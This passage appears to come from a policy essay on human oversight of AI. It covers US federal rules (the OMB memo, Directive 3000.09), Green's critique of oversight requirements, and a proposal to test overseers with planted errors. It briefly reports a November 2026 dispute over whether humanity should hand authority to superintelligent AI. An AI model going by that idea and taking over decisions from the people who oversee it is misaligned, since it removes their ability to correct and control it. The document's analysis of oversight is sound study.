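Civilian agencies in the United States follow a memo on artificial intelligence from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run. The memo replaced a version from the Biden administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both versions to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

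OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, for example, people's rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. Agencies must test such a system before using it, get an independent reviewer to examine its likely impact, monitor it, and stop using it if they can't properly reduce its risks. They must also periodically train and assess its operators on interpreting and acting on its output. This requirement comes closer to testing performance than the EU's awareness clause does, though the memo sets no pass mark.

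An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has since allowed its own chief AI officer to waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses, as long as the law and government-wide policy allow it.

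As long as the National Hurricane Center weighs DeepMind's model against several others, the model may not count as a "principal basis" for its warnings. It would count if forecasters came to copy it. The stricter practices might therefore start to apply only after forecasters had come to depend on the model.

### The Defense Department

OMB's memo doesn't cover national security systems. For weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and controls that trained operators readily understand. The Cove, an Australian Army website, treats the 2023 version as the current US standard.

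The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably doesn't cover planning software such as Thunderforge. A commander could choose Plan A based on a forecast that nobody on the staff understood, and the directive would apply only to some of the weapons later used to carry out the plan.

It also requires only that weapons allow people to use judgment. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would make the department "ensure personnel exercise" judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft is stronger, because an operator who is free to use judgment may still approve everything without thinking.

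The Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI cover more than weapons, but they aren't binding. In October 2026 Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them meant to improve tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

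### The dispute of November 2026

All of these rules assume that people should keep control of important decisions, and in November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether that should last. Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. The report also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both defended human control. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes even if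 it would be more efficient, from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In his full post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he calls his view of automating tasks "mixed". Axios stood by its report. The distinction is clear for cars and drugs but less so for planning. Forecasting the result of a military plan is a task, but if commanders can no longer judge the forecast, the AI that produces it has largely made the decision.

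### Green's critique

People may not be able to oversee machines, even if they should. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction that an agency can get around by having somebody approve every output. Fourteen stressed officials' discretion to disagree with the algorithm. But people often use discretion badly. US judges, for example, frequently override recommendations to release defendants, which keeps more people in jail. The other seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it.

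Green borrows Bainbridge's description of oversight as "an impossible task". Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. How hard this is depends on how often the machine errs. Let e be the share of its forecasts that are wrong, h the share of those that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of good forecasts that the reviewer spoils. Reviewing reduces the number of errors only if

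h × e > f × (1 − e).

| Machine's error rate | Most good forecasts a reviewer can spoil, if they correct half of the errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

Green is right that better machines are harder to oversee, but "impossible" is too strong. A reviewer who forecasts worse than the machine overall can still pass this test by knowing about a few broken legs and changing the forecast only in those cases. The test is also easier to pass when missed errors do more harm than spoiled forecasts. If they do ten times as much harm, the limit in the last row rises to 5%.

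Green would reply that if an algorithm leaves out something essential, the agency should fix the algorithm or stop using it. That is good advice when the omission is predictable, as with a risk score that ignores half of what a judge has to weigh. But nobody can list in advance every unusual event, such as a broken leg, that would make a forecast wrong.

Green also objects that oversight makes flawed systems look safe and shifts the blame to the people who operate them. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A retailer could similarly blame a planner for approving a bad order that they had ten seconds to check.

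The newer rules partly address this objection. Article 14 requires oversight in addition to the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Under OMB's memo, a system can count as high-impact whether or not a person reviews its output, so an agency can't avoid the other safeguards just by having someone approve that output. But neither rule goes as far as Green, who wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

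### When oversight can work

Green calls it an open question how much oversight could improve with better design. In one encouraging case Green cites, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm they used to screen reports of child neglect.

Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, where people often had little time or never learned whether they had been right. Hurricane forecasters have time for each storm, the authority to depart from the guidance, long training and published scores, which may help explain their success with sudden strengthening. Scoring may be especially important, as the Weather Service's weekly rankings suggested in the 1970s. But these conditions don't guarantee success, as the same forecasters' results on storm tracks show. Article 26 requires training and authority, and arguably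 time, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how well the overseers do.

### A requirement that an auditor could check

None of these rules requires evidence that people can still judge outcomes without the machine. The assessments in OMB's memo come closest, but they concern how well operators use the machine's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective human oversight as a key example of what traditional compliance testing can't easily address. An auditor can confirm that a stop button exists, but would need an experiment to find out whether an engineer would know when to press it.

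For the water company, a requirement that an auditor could check might include:

- a list of the failures that engineers must be able to catch, and how quickly
- engineers' own forecasts for a random sample of days, recorded before they see the system's and starting before the company introduces it
- a regular test in a simulator with planted errors, which counts both the errors caught and the good forecasts wrongly rejected
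- the time engineers actually get for each decision
- pass marks set in advance, and a consequence for failing.

To tell whether the system had made the engineers' own forecasts worse, the company would also need scores from engineers who had never used it, perhaps in a district due to get it later.

Planted errors have a precedent in airport security, where X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag to test whether the screener notices. People who expect planted errors may pay more attention than usual. This would be useful if the errors could appear at any time, but if they appeared only on test days, the scores would overstate how well people usually perform.

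The tests would have to be fairly large. An engineer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so a pass mark of 80% would mean little for one person. If a team catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. With one error in every five cases and three minutes per case, a test of that size would take the team 25 hours. A water company could manage that once a year, but it would be hard to justify for decisions about milk.

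If the engineers still failed after more training, the company would have to stop counting them as a safeguard and install something that doesn't depend on their judgment, such as a relief valve that opens by itself when the pressure gets too high.
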